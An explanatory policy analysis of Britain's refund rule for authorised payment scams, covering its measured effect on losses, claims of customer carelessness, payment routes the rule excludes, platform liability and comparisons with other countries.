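The interviews are more direct evidence. One firm outside the old code said the rule prompted a review led by its chief executive. The firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed, which included software to hold risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms knew that their regulator had commissioned the research, which may have influenced their answers. The rule probably caused part of the 21% fall, but nobody can say how much. The Payment Systems Regulator went further, announcing nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year "due to the policy".

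One bank added a notice to its app showing whether it was really calling the customer, which is relevant to scams that use cloned voices. It also introduced new rules for spotting this kind of fraud, and reported that scams impersonating it fell by more than 70%. The figure is self-reported and doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, but it is the best evidence so far that such notices help.

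The rule also cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention. The total refund bill didn't change, because losses fell while firms refunded a larger share of them.

| Effect, per year | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams the study could measure | 73 |
| Extra costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| If scams that victims report late fell as much as the others | +18 |
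| If the rule caused the whole rise in scam transfers abroad | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

Frontier Economics believes the true benefit is positive, because AI tools and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule. That is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. The table also leaves out the distress that victims avoided and the inconvenience to customers whose payments the new controls delayed.

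### Why the same period shows a fall and a rise

UK Finance reports that scam losses rose over much of the same period. The two counts differ mainly in how they date a scam. Suppose a woman pays a fake trading site in March 2024, realises in August 2025 that it was a scam, and has her claim settled that October. Frontier Economics would count the loss in 2024, before the rule took effect, while UK Finance would count it in 2025.

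| Losses counted | Dated by | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics, scams reported within six months | Payment | 2023 and the year from October 2024 | −21% |
| Frontier Economics, same firms | Claim | Second halves of 2023 and 2025 | +20% |
| UK Finance, without investment scams | Closing of the claim | Second halves of 2023 and 2025 | +21% |
| UK Finance, consumers' domestic transfers | Closing of the claim | 2024 and 2025 | +20% |
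| UK Finance, all authorised scams | Closing of the claim | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | +22% |

The payment date is the right one for judging the rule, because a bank can't prevent a scam that has already happened. The claim date is better for estimating what refunds will cost this year.

Late claims don't explain the whole gap. Claims rose by a fifth even in the third row, which leaves out investment scams, the type Frontier Economics stresses. Those take 18 months to report on average, according to a firm that handles victims' claims. Another reason for the gap is that the 21% fall is an average over a year in which scams became more common again. The number of scam payments averaged 34,700 a month after the rule, down from 39,600, but it reached 44,600 in June 2025. Most of the increase came from small payments, such as those for goods that never arrived.

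The six-month limit could also hide some fraud. In 2023, about 80% of reported losses were discovered within six months. If that share had dropped to 63%, measured losses would have fallen by 21% even with no change in the true amount. A shift that large in so short a time is unlikely. But scammers who can use chatbots to befriend victims for months will lower that share, and this method will then increasingly overstate the rule's effect.

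Authorised scams cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, and the number of cases rose by 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Some of these scams will date from before the rule. The trade body UK Finance says in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that refunds have helped victims but are not stopping the fraud. Its members pay those refunds, so they would gain if someone else shared the cost.

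### Whether refunds make people careless

Banks have long objected that people who expect a refund will take less care. One firm told Frontier Economics that nobody will bother to check before buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace if the bank covers the loss.

The usual reply, that firms rarely refuse a claim for carelessness, is weak evidence that reimbursement has not made customers careless. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), firms refused about 1,700 claims, or 2%, on that ground in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 3% over the previous four quarters. But firms may refuse only for gross carelessness, which they say is hard to establish. One firm refused more than a quarter of its claims for this reason while others refused none, so the rate depends on the firm as well as its customers. Nobody recorded such refusals before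 the rule, so the current rate can't be compared with an earlier one.

The regulator's survey is more useful. In August 2025, only 23% of adults thought they had heard of the rule, and only 4% were sure. People can't become less careful because of a rule they don't know about. They could still do so if they assume that banks will refund them, but only 27% were confident of a refund if they sent money to a fraudster. The figure was 53% among people who had already had a refund, so if refunds make people careless, it should show up in this group. The share of claims from repeat claimants has been rising, but the rise began before the rule and didn't speed up afterwards.

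Any carelessness would most likely show up in small purchases, and the number of payments in purchase scams has risen by more than 10% since the rule began. But scammers also have a reason to prefer small sums, because banks seldom question them. Some firms reported that scammers had begun splitting large payments into small ones to avoid the new controls.

The 21% fall already includes any harm from carelessness, because it measures how much scammers took. If customers became less careful in the first year, better controls or other changes more than made up for it. That balance could change as more people learn about the rule. A bank could test whether knowing about refund rights makes customers less careful by telling a random group about them, then comparing how often that group and other customers fall for scams.

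False claims, in which a customer invents a scam to get a refund, are a separate risk. Firms rejected 0.2% of claims for this reason. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but all of the increase came from one group of firms. A false claim is hard to prove within five days, so the true number is probably higher than the number of rejections.

The survey suggests the opposite problem is larger. About half of the victims who got no refund hadn't tried to get one. Of those, 46% didn't realise they could, and 32% thought the scam was their own fault.

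### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers bank transfers within Britain to an account the victim doesn't control. It doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between two accounts at the same bank, and scams using all three have grown.

| Route outside the rule | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' transfers abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges (estimate) | £59 million | £153 million |
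| Transfers within one bank | Under 2,000 cases | Nearly 18,000 cases |

The rise in transfers abroad is the clearest sign of displacement, because these losses had been steady from 2020 to 2023. If the rule caused the whole rise, more than half of its apparent savings were losses that moved abroad. The evidence is less clear for cryptocurrency losses, which were already growing before the regulator settled the rule and dipped slightly after it took effect. Many firms also include them in the totals that fell by 21%, so subtracting the whole cryptocurrency increase from the rule's savings would count some of it twice.

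The rule doesn't cover transfers within one bank, because it applies to payment networks and these transfers never reach one. This gap is strange, since a bank that holds both accounts can see both ends of the scam. Which?, a British consumer group, has criticised the sharp rise in scams involving these transfers and transfers abroad.

The rule also excludes transfers between a victim's own accounts, unless the victim didn't really control the second account. If a scammer has someone move savings to a new account at another bank and then on to a mule, the rule still covers the second transfer. If the new account is at a cryptocurrency exchange, a route investment scammers often use, the rule covers neither transfer. It doesn't cover cash or gold handed to a courier either.

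To be reimbursed, victims must report a scam within 13 months, well short of the 18-month average for investment scams. That average comes from 594 cases in which victims had sought help with a claim, and these may be slower than most. Even so, many investment victims will probably miss the deadline, and AI chatbots could make such scams last longer by keeping up contact with victims. Investment fraud is also the costliest kind of authorised scam in Britain, at £126.3 million in the first half of 2026. The £85,000 cap on reimbursement matters less, since more than 99% of eligible claims fall below it.

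These exclusions explain why published refund rates differ so much. The regulator's 88% covers only losses that firms had accepted as eligible, while Frontier Economics' 65% covers all confirmed scam losses, including many outside the rule. The 65% is a better guide to a typical victim's chances, but it is an average across firms that individually refunded between 21% and 94%. Those rates vary partly because firms record cases differently and partly because some have more customers who lose money through cryptocurrency.

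### Platforms and phone companies

In Britain, only payment firms refund scam victims, though many scams start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of authorised scam cases started on online platforms, accounting for 33% of losses. Another 16% started on phone networks and also accounted for 33% of losses.

The case for making platforms pay is strongest for purchase scams, which make up 69% of cases. When someone pays £400 for a laptop that doesn't exist, the bank sees an ordinary payment. One firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent". The marketplace can see that the seller opened the account yesterday, has posted the same photograph in six cities and has already drawn complaints. If a refund rule leaves out the marketplace, the bank bears the cost even though it has less information.

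But platforms can't see the payment, and they may not know whether the laptop arrived. Liability could lead them to demand identity documents from every casual seller or to drop small sellers. Sharing the loss with a third firm would also weaken each bank's reason to prevent it, as the equal split already does. It would be best to make platforms liable for what they can control, such as leaving up an advertisement after someone has reported it.

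UK Finance wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose tougher duties on the largest platforms. It also proposes compulsory checks on sellers, secure payment within marketplaces and financial contributions from technology and phone companies. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use. According to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), a formal consultation on the refund policy is due in December.

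### Liability in other countries

Britain makes firms pay for successful scams even if they did nothing wrong, while most other governments that have acted make firms pay only if they broke a duty.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing. The bank pays if it failed in a listed duty, such as alerting the customer to outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed in its own, the phone company pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes scams in which victims made the payments themselves, which account for most reported cases. It also leaves out social media and messaging platforms, which Singapore regulates through separate codes of practice.

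Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, is broader. It allows the government to impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with large fines for breaches. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund. They may struggle to show what a platform knew or what a bank's software flagged.

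In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed to make both banks and platforms liable in some cases. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, if the customer reports the fraud to the police. Platforms would have to compensate banks if they knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. These rules do not apply yet. Scams are a growing share of payment fraud in some member states. The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams* reports that authorised scams accounted for €74.8 million of Irish payment fraud, more than 45% of the total by value, up from 35% in 2024.

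In the United States, refund rights generally still cover only unauthorised transfers, and this is unlikely to change soon. PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced bills in June to give banks more freedom to fight payment fraud. According to Pape's *GOP fraud plan* (2026), the committee's Republican majority then declined to make banks bear losses from authorised scams, but backed slower access to deposited funds.

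| | Who pays when the victim made the transfer | What platforms owe |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Both banks, within limits | No share of refunds |
| Singapore | The victim | Duties under separate codes |
| Australia | The victim, unless a firm failed in its duties | Compensation if they failed in their duties |
| EU (agreed, not yet in force) | The bank, mainly if the scammer posed as the bank | Compensation to banks if they ignored known fraud |
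| United States | Usually the victim | No federal duty to refund |

Making banks liable only when they fail a listed duty is fairer to a bank that did everything possible, and it gives customers more reason to be careful. But a bank that has met every duty gains little by doing more, even when criminals change their methods. This matters more as AI speeds up those changes. Making banks liable for losses even when they have met such duties gives them a reason to use whatever works, including controls no regulator has thought of. No study has compared the two approaches directly.

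### What to choose

The British evidence favours governments making both the sending and receiving banks liable for scams in which the victim authorises the payment. It also favours extending this rule to transfers within one bank and, where possible, to payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges. The deadline for claims should run from the day the victim discovers the scam. Platforms should pay when they leave up a scam that someone has reported.

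Households in Britain should treat the refund as insurance with large exclusions. Before moving savings to a new bank, they can check its refund record in the rankings that Which? publishes. A request to pay abroad, or to buy cryptocurrency first, is a reason to stop, partly because paying that way may remove the right to a refund. Victims should report the scam at once and claim a refund even if they feel foolish. Larger companies have no such protection and must rely on their own call-backs and approvals.

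A refund rule is failing if losses drop on the payment routes it covers but rise by as much on others, or if similar firms refuse very different shares of claims. It is a bad sign if a bank keeps refunding victims who paid into accounts at the same few firms, because the bank could have slowed or blocked those payments. If refunds rise while prevention spending stays flat, the bank has started to treat scams as a running cost.
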